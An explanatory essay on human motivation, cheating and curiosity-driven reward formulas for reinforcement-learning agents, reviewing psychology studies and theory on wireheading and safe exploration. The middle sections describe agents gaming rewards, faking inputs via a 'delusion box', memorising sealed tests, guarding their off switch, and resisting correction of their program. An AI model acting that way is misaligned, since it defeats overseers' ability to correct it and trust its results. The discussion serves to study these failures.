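Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford (2014) pooled 40 years of research from schools, workplaces and laboratories on how intrinsic motivation and incentives relate to performance. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better, whether or not they were also working for an incentive. When the researchers considered both together, intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation mattered less when the incentive depended directly on performance.

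Butler's word-making study fits this pattern, since participants who expected a grade made more words but shorter ones. But much of the evidence about interest is correlational. Steinmayr (2026), in *Learning and motivation*, points out that motivated students also differ from others in intelligence and personality, which predict achievement too. Similarly, a talented programmer may enjoy programming because she is good at it. If so, getting a weaker programmer to enjoy it would not lead to equally good code.

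Economists have tested the effects of pay more directly. Standard economic theory predicts that people will do more of something if it pays better. In 1970 Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors could reduce donations, because people give blood partly out of a sense of duty and payment might weaken it. The evidence on blood donation has been mixed. But if Titmuss was right about why payment could backfire, it gives people a new reason to donate while weakening their sense of duty, and whether it helps depends on which effect is larger.

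Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found that paying Israeli high-school students to collect money for charity door to door reduced the amount they collected. One group was unpaid, another was promised 1% of what they collected, and a third was promised 10%. The researchers funded the payments, not the charity. The students on 1% collected the least, and those on 10% collected slightly less than the unpaid students. A small payment may have led students to see the collection as a badly paid job rather than a good deed. In Deci's experiments, interest fell after payment stopped, but here the paid students did worse while they were still earning.

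Michael Gibbs, Susanne Neckermann and Christoph Siemroth (2017) studied a technology company that asked employees to suggest improvements. Randomly chosen teams received rewards for suggestions the company approved. More people on those teams took part and their ideas were better, though the total number of ideas hardly changed. The researchers found no sign that the rewards had reduced employees' own interest.

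Incentives don't always increase quantity at the expense of quality. These employees earned nothing for a bad idea because somebody checked each idea before paying. Rewarding quality works if the person judging it can recognise good work. If the judge relies on something easier to count, people can earn the reward by producing that instead.

### Do interested students cheat less?

A pupil who copies a neighbour's answers gets the mark without the knowledge it was supposed to measure. This is the closest human equivalent to reward hacking, and researchers have spent decades studying how such cheating relates to motivation. Most of them distinguish a learning orientation (wanting to understand or master something) from a performance orientation (wanting to show ability or win approval). Copying may help a pupil who wants to look good at fractions, but not one who wants to understand them.

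The largest recent analysis is by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Academic Cheating, Achievement Orientations, and Culture Values*, who pooled 80 studies with 40,867 participants in 27 countries. Students with a stronger learning orientation cheated less, with a correlation of −0.16. Students with a stronger performance orientation cheated more, with a correlation of 0.09. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.)

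These relationships are weak, so knowing what motivates a student would barely help a teacher guess who had cheated. Suppose researchers split students into halves by how much they want to learn, and separately by how much they cheat. With a correlation of −0.16, about 45% of the students who are keener to learn would fall in the half that cheats more, compared with 55% of the less keen. For performance orientation, the figures would be about 53% of the more performance-oriented students and 47% of the less performance-oriented.

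Zhao and colleagues found that students with more of one orientation tended to have slightly more of the other, so the two are not opposites. The link between performance orientation and cheating varied widely from study to study. It was positive in one American study and negative in a Chinese one, and on average it was stronger in countries where people are more comfortable with uncertainty.

*Student Motivation and Academic Dishonesty* (Krou, 2019) examined a wider range of motives. Cheating was less common among students who were intrinsically motivated, and also among those who felt capable of the work or thought it would be useful to them. It was more common among students who had no motivation for the work. In a version of this analysis that Krou published with Carlton Fong and Meagan Hoff in 2021, performance goals had no reliable link with cheating on average.

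The result for usefulness matters because wanting to learn something useful is an extrinsic motive. A trainee nurse may find drug calculations tedious and still refuse to copy the answers, because she will need to get the doses right. In Ryan and Deci's terms, she has identified with the reason for the task. If this kind of motive protects against cheating as effectively as interest does, people who want honest work from an AI system may not need it to find the work interesting.

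Nearly all of these studies rely on students to report their own cheating. This especially affects the results for performance orientation, since people who care about looking competent have a reason to hide cheating. In the few studies that gave students a chance to cheat and checked whether they took it, wanting to outperform others correlated with cheating at about 0.24, while surveys found almost no correlation. The true link may be stronger than the averages suggest, though too few studies have measured actual cheating to be sure.

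### Whether grades cause the cheating

Even a strong correlation would not show that working for grades makes students cheat. A student who can't follow algebra may both dislike it and copy the answers. Copying may also reduce his interest, by leaving gaps in his knowledge that make the next lesson harder to enjoy. And students who want to impress researchers may exaggerate their love of learning and deny that they cheat, which would produce a negative correlation between the two even if they were unrelated.

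The studies also mostly compare students who all receive grades but care about them to different degrees, so they don't show what would happen if a school stopped grading. Comparing schools with different policies can mislead too, because the schools may attract different students. In one survey of colleges, students at a college that gave written evaluations seemed more motivated than students at a college that gave grades, but Learning and the Brain's *True/False* notes that keen students may have chosen the college with written evaluations.

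Experiments can avoid these problems, and a few have tested steps by which grades might lead to cheating. Pulfrey, Buchs and Butera ran three in professional schools for *Why Grades Engender Performance-Avoidance Goals*. Students who expected a grade for a task became more concerned with not doing worse than others, compared with students who expected no grade. So grades can change students' goals, though the link between this goal and cheating is uncertain.

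Other experimenters have given students exercises that included questions they could solve only by cheating, and varied the instructions. Students cheated least on the first set of exercises when the instructions encouraged them to learn without pressuring them. This is stronger evidence that a person's goal affects whether they cheat than a survey would provide. But the effect was short-term, and it was weaker among students who placed a high value on power and achievement.

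Raising the stakes can increase cheating by teachers as well as students. To find Chicago teachers who had tampered with their pupils' tests, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for improbable runs of identical answers. They estimated that staff cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often this happened. Many of these teachers presumably cared about teaching, but an interest in the work doesn't remove the temptation to fake a score when a job or a school's reputation depends on it.

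People can also game a test without breaking its rules. In an essay about his own education, the startup investor Paul Graham (2019) describes how students prepare for an exam on medieval history. They ignore the best books on the period and memorise their lecture notes, which cover what the professor is likely to ask. Graham liked most of his classes but put grades first whenever they conflicted with learning. After finishing a paper, he never wrote another for fun.

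Graham thinks gaming tests becomes a habit. When he advised young founders, they kept asking for the trick to raising money, and he had to explain that investors want to invest in good companies. He blames years of schooling in which students won by finding the weaknesses in tests. This is one man's impression, and ambitious people may look for shortcuts whatever their schooling. Whether people who learn to game one test go on to game others matters as much as how often they cheat. Researchers can test this much more easily in language models.

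### The case for grades and pay

Many necessary tasks interest almost nobody. An essay on the blog Experimental History argues that students who need an outside reason to work may be in the wrong class, or that the teacher's rules and points have spoiled their curiosity. That is reasonable advice for an optional course, but it doesn't help much with a trainee nurse who can't skip drug calculations, or a hospital that needs its floors cleaned on a Sunday.

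Bardach and Murayama argue that a reward can also get someone to try something they later come to like. Effort has value even if no interest follows. Koenka and her colleagues found that grades raised achievement compared with no feedback, so a pupil may enjoy French less because of the grades and still speak it better.

Grades also help people other than the pupil. An employer can't watch an applicant study, and a university has more applicants than places. The education writer Doug Lemov argues that grades, although imperfect, are the best way to keep scarce places from going only to people with connections. If a school replaced grades with private comments, admissions officers would have to rely on something else, such as an interview or a family friend's recommendation.

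But a grade that helps strangers choose between people also gives those people a reason to game it. Graham suggests that students wouldn't be tempted to game grades if they were only advice, like a coach's remarks to an athlete. He also says that an exam would be much harder to game if it were a long conversation with the professor, and that reading good books would be a sensible way to prepare for it. Universities rarely examine students this way because they have too many, so they give everyone the same exam, and students prepare by studying past exams.

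## How interest in novelty can be written as a reward, and what has been proved about it

Developers who want a reinforcement-learning agent to take an interest in new things have to write a formula for interest. They usually add the result to the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β sets how much task reward the agent should give up for something interesting. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, adds the task reward and the intrinsic reward, which amounts to setting β to 1. He also considers agents that have no task and receive only the intrinsic reward. Choosing a formula for the intrinsic reward is harder than choosing β, because several formulas are called curiosity and they reward quite different behaviour.

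### Five formulas

The simplest formula uses visit counts. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s, a common bonus is

r = 1/√N(s)

so the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman analysed a bonus of this form in 2008. It suits a maze with a few dozen rooms. An agent with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so someone has to decide which images count as the same place.

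Another approach rewards prediction error. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and it earns more when the model is wrong. In a blog post, anruigu (2026) gives the version used by Deepak Pathak and colleagues:

r = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is what the agent observes now, aₜ is its action, φ(xₜ₊₁) is a summary of its next observation, and p is the probability its model gave that summary beforehand. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome the agent thought certain earns 0, and one it thought had a 1 in 8 chance earns 3. Schmidhuber described an agent with an error-based reward in 1990. He later called the idea optimistic because it assumes that a model will improve wherever its errors are large.

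Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If w(ν) is the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis ν before the observation, and w′(ν) is the probability afterwards, the reward is

r = Σ w′(ν) log₂ (w′(ν) / w(ν))

Suppose an agent is rewarded for gaining information, and it thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. It tries the handle and finds the door locked, so the probability it assigns to "locked" rises from 0.5 to 1 and it gains one bit of information. It gains nothing by trying the handle again. Schmidhuber traces this kind of reward for curious agents to work from 1995.

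Learning progress is the improvement in the agent's model. In Schmidhuber's version,

r = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

where C is the number of bits needed to store the model together with everything in the agent's history that the model gets wrong. If the agent finds a rule that shrinks its records from 1,000 bits to 900, it earns 100. This is why he also calls the reward compression progress. An earlier version, from 1991, rewarded expected improvements in prediction.

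Both models have to be tested on the same data. Otherwise an agent could look away from something unpredictable towards a blank wall, and the fall in its errors would count as progress. Oudeyer and Kaplan dealt with this problem in their work on robots by comparing errors only between similar situations.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much the agent can affect what it will observe:

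E(s) = max I(A; S′)

A is the agent's choice of actions, S′ is what its sensors read afterwards, and I is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A robot that can reach eight positions has 3 bits of empowerment, and a robot that can't move or affect anything has zero.

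Empowerment is a poor measure of interest in novelty because it rewards control, and an agent can have plenty of control in a room it knows perfectly. An agent that has been switched off can't affect anything, so this reward would give a capable agent a reason to keep people away from its off switch.

### A picture, some static and a pattern

An example shows how much the choice of formula matters. An agent can watch a still picture, random static or a pattern it can learn. The table gives its prediction error on each of four looks, and its total reward under a formula that rewards error and one that rewards progress (the previous error minus the current one).

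| | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Pattern | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

On the first look, the agent gets the same reward for error from the static and the pattern. After that it gets more from the static, which keeps yielding 1 per look for as long as the agent watches. An agent rewarded for error therefore ends up watching the static and learning nothing. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, but rolling dice can have the same effect, and so can anything too complicated for the agent's model to predict.

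An agent rewarded for progress chooses the pattern, which gives a reward of 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.2. The error is then 0.1, so the pattern can add at most another 0.1 in total, and the agent does better to look for something else.

The reward from visit counts depends on what the programmer counts. If each screen counts as one place, the agent earns 1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + 0.50 = 2.79 for looking at any screen four times. If each image counts separately, every burst of static is new and earns the full 1, so the agent earns 4 for four looks at the static and still earns 2.79 for four looks at the picture. As anruigu points out, a random signal stays novel forever without teaching the agent anything.

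Suppose the agent also has a cleaning job that earns 0.5 per step, and β is 2. If the intrinsic reward is for error, watching the static earns 2 per step and the agent never cleans. If the reward is for progress, the second and third looks at the pattern earn 0.8 and 0.6, but the fourth would earn only 0.4, so an agent that can foresee this goes back to cleaning after the third. Lowering β to 0.4 would also make the error-driven agent clean, but it would then ignore the pattern too.

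### Schmidhuber's account of interest

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, builds a general theory on the progress reward. He says that an observer finds something beautiful to the extent that the observer can describe it briefly, given what they already know. They find it interesting while that description is getting shorter. In his notation, interestingness is the rate of change of beauty:

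I = ∂B/∂t

where B is the negative of the number of bits the observer needs. A dark room is boring because the observer can already predict it completely, and a screen of white noise is boring because no amount of watching will make it more predictable. The same goes for music. Someone who has just heard a song ten times has nothing left to learn from it, but a song in a wholly unfamiliar style may sound like noise. The best choice is somewhere in between, and it will be different for a different listener.

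In this theory, an agent can expect to learn in a place it has never visited. Schmidhuber imagines a world of red and blue boxes in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains noise. After opening a few boxes, the agent can become interested in red boxes in general and learn to open the next unopened one.

Schmidhuber applies the same idea to science, art and jokes. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that replaces many separate records of falling apples, so finding it was an unusually large step in compression. His evidence about people is mostly anecdotal. He noticed himself grinning in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling, and saw his daughter grin when she learned to stand.

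A progress reward can fail to keep an agent working on hard research problems, because what looks like noise depends on the learner. The digits of π come from a short program, but a learner that only looks for statistical regularities will never predict them better than chance, and will lose interest. A hard problem can also look like noise for a long time before the learner makes any progress. If the error on the learnable pattern had stayed at 1 for a hundred looks before it began to fall, the agent would have had no more reason to watch the pattern during those looks than to watch the static. Schmidhuber accepts that his agents will get bored with whatever seems likely to stay unpredictable. Someone who wants an AI to spend years on a difficult proof would need to give it some other reason to continue.

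### Whether an agent can fake its own progress

An agent rewarded for progress might find a way to raise its reward without learning. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, proved that under certain conditions it can't do this for long. They measure the agent's error on a fixed test that it can't choose or alter, and the reward for each step is the error before the step minus the error after it.

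The proof is short, and they checked its core in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. For the learnable pattern, the rewards add up to

(1.0 − 0.6) + (0.6 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9

When the rewards are added up, the middle terms cancel, so the agent's total reward equals its real improvement from start to finish, whatever it does along the way. Static can't keep producing reward forever either, because even a perfect model has some error on random data, and once the agent's model gets down to that level it can't improve any further.

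Mittal and Gupta also worked out what breaks the guarantee. One way is to reward improvements without penalizing setbacks, because an agent could then learn the pattern, forget it and learn it again, earning 0.9 each time. Another is to score the agent on data it selects itself. In their experiments, this overstated the agent's progress on the sealed test by a factor of about 40.

A real test also has a limited number of questions. If a model's error on those questions can differ from its true error by at most Δ, total reward can exceed real improvement by at most 2Δ, because the total depends only on the model's error at the start and at the end. But a large network may be able to memorise the questions, which makes Δ large. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a small test, it appeared to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on fresh questions. An agent that can keep checking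 its score can cause problems even if the questions are hidden. An attacker who saw the exact scores but not the questions broke the guarantee in all 20 runs, though rounding the scores prevented this.

The practical benefit was modest. Mittal and Gupta gave a learner 24 kinds of puzzle that it could learn and 8 that were random. When rewarded for error, it spent 50% of its training on the random ones. When rewarded for progress on the sealed test, it spent 22% on them, only slightly less than the 25% expected if it had chosen puzzles at random.

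The guarantee doesn't cover Schmidhuber's formula because the formula scores the agent on its own history, and the agent chooses what goes into that history. An agent could write itself a long series of easy puzzles and earn a reward for solving them, at least until its model learned how it was making them. Even a sealed test ensures only that progress on the test is real, and that progress could be in an unwanted skill, such as picking locks.

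### Agents that seek only knowledge

Other theorists have asked what a purely curious agent would do if it could think without limit. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world that fits what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists can use it to separate problems with a goal from problems caused by limited intelligence.

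Laurent Orseau replaced AIXI's reward with knowledge in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), so that the agent would not need a teacher to reward it. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives another reason to study such agents. A designer can choose any reward, but the amount of knowledge in an observation is fixed once the designer has chosen the agent's hypotheses and their initial probabilities.

There are two natural ways to define that amount, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, set them side by side. For a single observation e, they come to

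entropy = −Σ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

expected information = Σ w(ν) Σ ν(e) log₂ (ν(e) / ξ(e))

where ν(e) is the probability of e if hypothesis ν is true, and ξ(e) is the agent's overall probability for e, averaged across its hypotheses. Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about what it will see. Expected information is that uncertainty minus whatever would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true.

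An agent might have two buttons. One flips a coin that the agent knows is fair. The other turns on a lamp that is always red or always green, and the agent has no idea which. Before the first press, each result has an entropy of one bit. Pressing the lamp button removes all uncertainty about the lamp's colour, so the first press is worth one bit of information. Flipping the coin is worth nothing, because the agent already knows the coin is fair and a flip teaches it nothing more about the coin. After one press of the lamp button, an agent that seeks entropy will flip the coin forever, while an agent that seeks information has no reason to press either button again.

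The two definitions agree in a world without randomness, and Orseau intended his original agent, which sought entropy, for such worlds. In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he acknowledged that the agent could mistake noise for information and "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". So even an agent with unlimited intelligence can get stuck watching a noisy TV if its goal is slightly wrong.

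Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by having the agent seek information. They proved that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI need not do. They also showed that it avoids traps it could never leave, which makes sense because a trap would limit what it could learn.

### A device that fakes the inputs

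In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau ask which agents would cheat by using a delusion box, an imagined device between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace the input from the world with any other input.

A reward-maximiser would use the box, because its reward arrives through its sensors and it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 on average and the agent is 70% sure the box exists. Using the box is worth at least 0.7. Not using it is worth at most 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, even if the agent assumes it would get the maximum reward when there is no box. In general, the agent will use the box by the time its confidence passes 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward for honest work.

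Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box too. An agent whose goal is to observe some result can use the box to show itself that result. An agent rewarded for correct predictions can give itself predictable observations and be right every time. But the knowledge-seeker gains nothing from observations it has chosen itself, because it already knows what they will be and so can't use them to rule out any hypothesis about the world. To learn anything, it has to leave the box alone at least most of the time.

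This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that a curious AI would have less reason to fake its results. But Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" more often than theorems, and several of the assumptions are hard to meet in practice.

The agent must be able to predict its own program. An ideal agent can, but a real one may not know what a complicated simulation will do until the simulation runs. An agent rewarded for learning progress could build an invented world full of learnable patterns and study that instead of the real one. Schmidhuber's agents are even supposed to create new patterns as well as find them. A box with a source of random numbers would also attract an agent that seeks entropy.

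Ring and Orseau's agent itself judges possible futures by how much it would know in them, but most curious agents trained in practice get their intrinsic reward from a separate program. If such an agent came to pursue that reward as its goal, it would again be a reward-maximiser, and could tamper with the program instead of its sensors.

An agent can also leave the box alone without being curious. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed an agent that treats rewards as evidence about what it should value, and they restrict its actions so that it gains nothing by faking that evidence. Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the agent's goal from its model of the world instead of directly from its inputs. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he acknowledges that the model must be accurate. He gives the example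 of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while drying their hair. All these designs give the agent a goal that faked inputs can't satisfy. Knowledge is one such goal, and a clean kitchen could be another.

Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. In that world, a reward-maximiser with a delusion box only has to keep its program unchanged, so it behaves like an agent whose sole aim is survival. The knowledge-seeker still has to go out and learn. Although it doesn't deceive itself, it would also try to stop anyone from changing its program, and so may resist correction, because a changed agent might no longer choose actions that lead to knowledge.

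### When exploring is fatal

In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". A later theorem takes up that possibility. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that explore enough to guarantee that they will eventually act as well as possible. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value V of a way of acting is the average reward it can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. The guarantee is that, with probability 1,

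V\*(history) − V(history) → 0

where V\* is the best value possible from the agent's present position. The agent must achieve this in every computable world, because it doesn't know which one it is in. This is a weaker demand than it may seem. An agent that has fallen down a well satisfies it by doing as well as anyone can at the bottom.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real world, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action ever brings the agent close to perfect reward from then on. Given this, any event will either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent will stop getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will be either destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and his colleagues use "incapacitated" because an agent in the real world with no way to destroy itself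 must have lost much of its power to act. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital who isn't allowed a pen.

The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has pulled a lever 1,000 times without any benefit and will never pull it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far, except that the next pull leads to perfect reward forever. In that world the agent would miss the reward permanently, which would break its guarantee. It can't rule out that world without pulling the lever, so it must pull again, and the same reasoning applies after every later pull. The No Heaven assumption matters here because an agent that already had perfect reward wouldn't be missing anything.

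The argument applies to whole plans as well as single actions, so the agent must carry out every computable plan repeatedly, in every kind of situation that keeps coming up. If one of those plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500, and its chance of survival approaches zero as the attempts continue.

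One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent with the guarantee would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

### Curious agents outside the theorem

Many curious agents don't keep trying everything forever. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to be worth the reward it gives up, and Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it stops. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing at first but may start giving 1 forever at some unknown time, and the agent initially puts the chance that it never will at 50%. At the start, trying the uncertain button once is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If the button still gives nothing at step 100, the agent puts the chance that it ever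 will at 1 in 103. Trying again is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent never tries it again, even if the button would have started giving 1 at step 200.

An agent that seeks information can also stop exploring. In another of their examples, two levers pay out at unknown rates, and the expected information from one more pull shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of pulls so far. If β is fixed and each pull carries a small penalty, the agent will eventually stop pulling. The theorem does cover two information-seeking agents, BayesExp and Inq, because their designers built them to meet the guarantee in every computable world.

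The theorem also gives no time limit, so an agent that satisfies its conditions might run for a thousand years before anything terrible happens. And it has little bearing on a video game that restarts after every death, because no mistake there is permanent. Much reinforcement-learning research assumes that an agent can always get back to where it was.

An agent that the theorem doesn't cover can still be in danger. A bonus that shrinks with each attempt does not protect the agent if the first attempt is fatal. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's information-seeking agent avoids traps, but an agent can deliberately avoid a trap only if it has reason to suspect one. In an unfamiliar world, the actions the agent knows least about also offer it the most information.

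### Leaving the exploration to a mentor

Cohen and his colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the world and about the mentor's behavior if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

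They proved that the probability of Mentee handing control to its mentor falls to zero, and that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. It can do better, because the mentor has to be safe but need not be skilful. This is weaker than a guarantee that the agent will eventually act as well as possible, but it doesn't require the agent to try everything.

They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares contained dispensers that gave 1 point three-quarters of the time, and others contained traps in which an agent lost 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three agents built to meet the stronger guarantee, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps.

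A simpler precaution would be to let a person veto dangerous actions, which Cohen and his colleagues think is better when the person can recognise every danger in time. They prefer a mentor in complicated settings, where a dangerous plan may be so unfamiliar that a person would neither think of it nor recognise the danger if an agent proposed it. Mentee is still not safe in general, because it acts on its own judgment most of the time and may wrongly conclude from what the mentor has shown it that an untried action is harmless.

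## Experiments on what makes people curious

Engineers can choose which formula an artificial agent follows, but psychologists have to find out by experiment whether people follow novelty, surprise or learning progress. They do this by setting up situations where the three lead to different choices.

### Infants and boxes

*The Goldilocks Effect* (Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin, 2012) reports an experiment on babies, who can't be following instructions. Forty-two infants aged seven to eight months watched animations in which a patterned screen rose and fell, sometimes revealing an object such as a toy truck and sometimes nothing. Some objects appeared nearly every time, some hardly ever, and others were hard to predict. Each animation ran until an eye-tracker detected that the infant had looked away for more than a second.

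The researchers measured the complexity of each event as −log₂ p, where p is the probability that a simple statistical learner would have estimated for it from counts of the earlier events. If an object has appeared ten times out of ten, the learner estimates an 11 in 12 chance that it will appear again, so another appearance carries only about 0.13 bits. An empty space has a 1 in 12 chance and carries about 3.6 bits. Infants tended to look away at both extremes and were most likely to keep watching events of about 1.25 bits, which have a probability of roughly 42%.

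The effect was small and only just statistically significant. It was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 other infants watched objects pop out of three boxes.

The infants also turned away from the most surprising events, so a simple preference for surprise can't explain these results. But the results don't show that infants follow learning progress either. An object that appears at random half of the time carries about one bit of information at every reveal, which is close to the rate the infants preferred, and it continues to do so after there is nothing left to learn. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting effort on what they already know or can't learn. They also mention an older theory in which moderate complexity produces a comfortable level of arousal.

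Two studies by Francesco Poli's group looked more directly at learning progress. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 children played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding and could switch characters at any time. They preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more progress, and the children who cared most about progress also learned better. An earlier experiment, *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), found that participants stayed longer where they were learning faster. Where they went next depended on how much they expected to learn there and how new it looked.

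Poli's group has since tried building this kind of curiosity into machines. In an abstract quoted by Bownds (2026), in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, they report testing 275 infants and then letting neural networks choose among 20 tasks in a similar way. When the networks also had brain-like physical limits, complex structures and abilities emerged. This makes it plausible that curiosity contributes to how minds develop, but a simulation can't show that infants' brains develop the same way.

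### Monsters that can and can't be understood

The most thorough test of learning progress in adults is *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021). The researchers analysed data from 382 people who played an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one member, guessed which of two foods it liked and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined what they ate. In the second, they differed in two features, but only one determined the food. In the third, both features did. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

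Everyone tried each family 15 times and then had 250 turns to spend as they wished. The researchers randomly chose about half of the players to be told to learn as much as possible about all four families, because there would be a test. The rest could do as they liked. Everyone earned $1 however well they played. The two groups divided their turns like this:

| Family | Expecting a test | Free to do as they liked |
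|---|---|---|
| One feature | 21% | 33% |
| Two features, one matters | 19% | 21% |
| Two features, both matter | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

Players who expected a test spent more than a third of their turns on the family that nobody could learn. They still learned more overall, with 88 of the 196 mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who were free to do as they liked. So the external goal made people challenge themselves more, but also led some to work on random material they couldn't learn.

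This doesn't contradict Deci's experiments, because nobody paid the players for correct answers. They had a goal but could decide how to reach it, and Ten and colleagues think this freedom is why the goal helped. The 52 are interesting because nobody had asked them to learn anything, and they had no obvious use for knowing what imaginary monsters eat.

To find out what players were following, the researchers fitted a formula to each person's choices:

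attraction of a family = w₁ × recent accuracy + w₂ × recent progress

Accuracy is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with that family, and progress is the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those turns. A player with a negative w₁ seeks out the family they get wrong most often, which in this game is the random one, while a player with a positive w₂ seeks out families they are getting better at. The formula with both terms did better than the versions with only one for more than 70% of players in each group.

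Following their own progress also seems to have helped people avoid the noise. Among players who mainly chose families where they were improving, 64% mastered all three learnable ones, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families where they made errors. The theory predicts this difference, but the researchers grouped players by their behaviour, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

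w₂ averaged close to zero in both groups but varied a great deal between individuals. Learning progress helps to predict what people choose partly because some of them are drawn to it and others avoid it, so these results don't show that people in general seek it.

### A maze with a random region

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people behaved much more like an agent stuck in front of a noisy TV. Participants moved through a maze of 61 images by choosing one of three disks under each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Partway along the route to the goals, one disk led into a region of 50 images, where two of the three disks led to another of the 50 at random. The third disk always led back to the main route, and the region contained no money.

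Each of the 57 participants in the analysis had to reach a goal five times. The researchers arranged the maze so that, in practice, everyone would keep finding the same goal, and they randomly chose how much it paid each person. After the first round, people whose goal paid 4 francs knew there was nothing better to find, while those whose goal paid 2 francs knew that two better ones existed.

As expected, people in the 2-franc group searched longer and spent more of their time in the random region. But they showed no sign of giving up, and searched about as long in the fifth round as in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept going into the random region. Being lost doesn't fully explain this behavior, because 30 of the 57 participants reconstructed the whole route to the last image before the goal when asked to draw a map afterwards.

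An ideal agent seeking information gain, unlike one seeking novelty or surprise, would have lost interest in the region once it understood that the region was random. Modirshanechi and colleagues compared the three as explanations of what people did, and novelty fitted best.

The 2-franc group had some reason to keep exploring. They had been promised better goals, had not found them, and could see a large region that they hadn't fully explored. Their optimism about money and their taste for novelty both encouraged them to explore it, and Modirshanechi and colleagues think that this optimism controls how much weight people give to novelty. The wandering of the 4-franc group is clearer evidence of attraction to novelty, though only some of them did it.

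One possible reason people followed progress with the monsters but novelty in the maze is that players learned after every monster guess whether they were right, so they could notice themselves improving. The maze gave no such feedback. People may follow progress when they can see it and otherwise fall back on novelty. If so, curiosity might not keep a researcher or a machine on course through a long problem with no early signs of success.

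### Children, adults and agents in the same game

A task with four families of monsters is much more limited than the open-ended exploring that people do outside a laboratory. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared how adults, children aged 8 to 12 and artificial agents played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Players gather wood, stone and food, make tools, fight, and try to stay alive in a randomly generated world.

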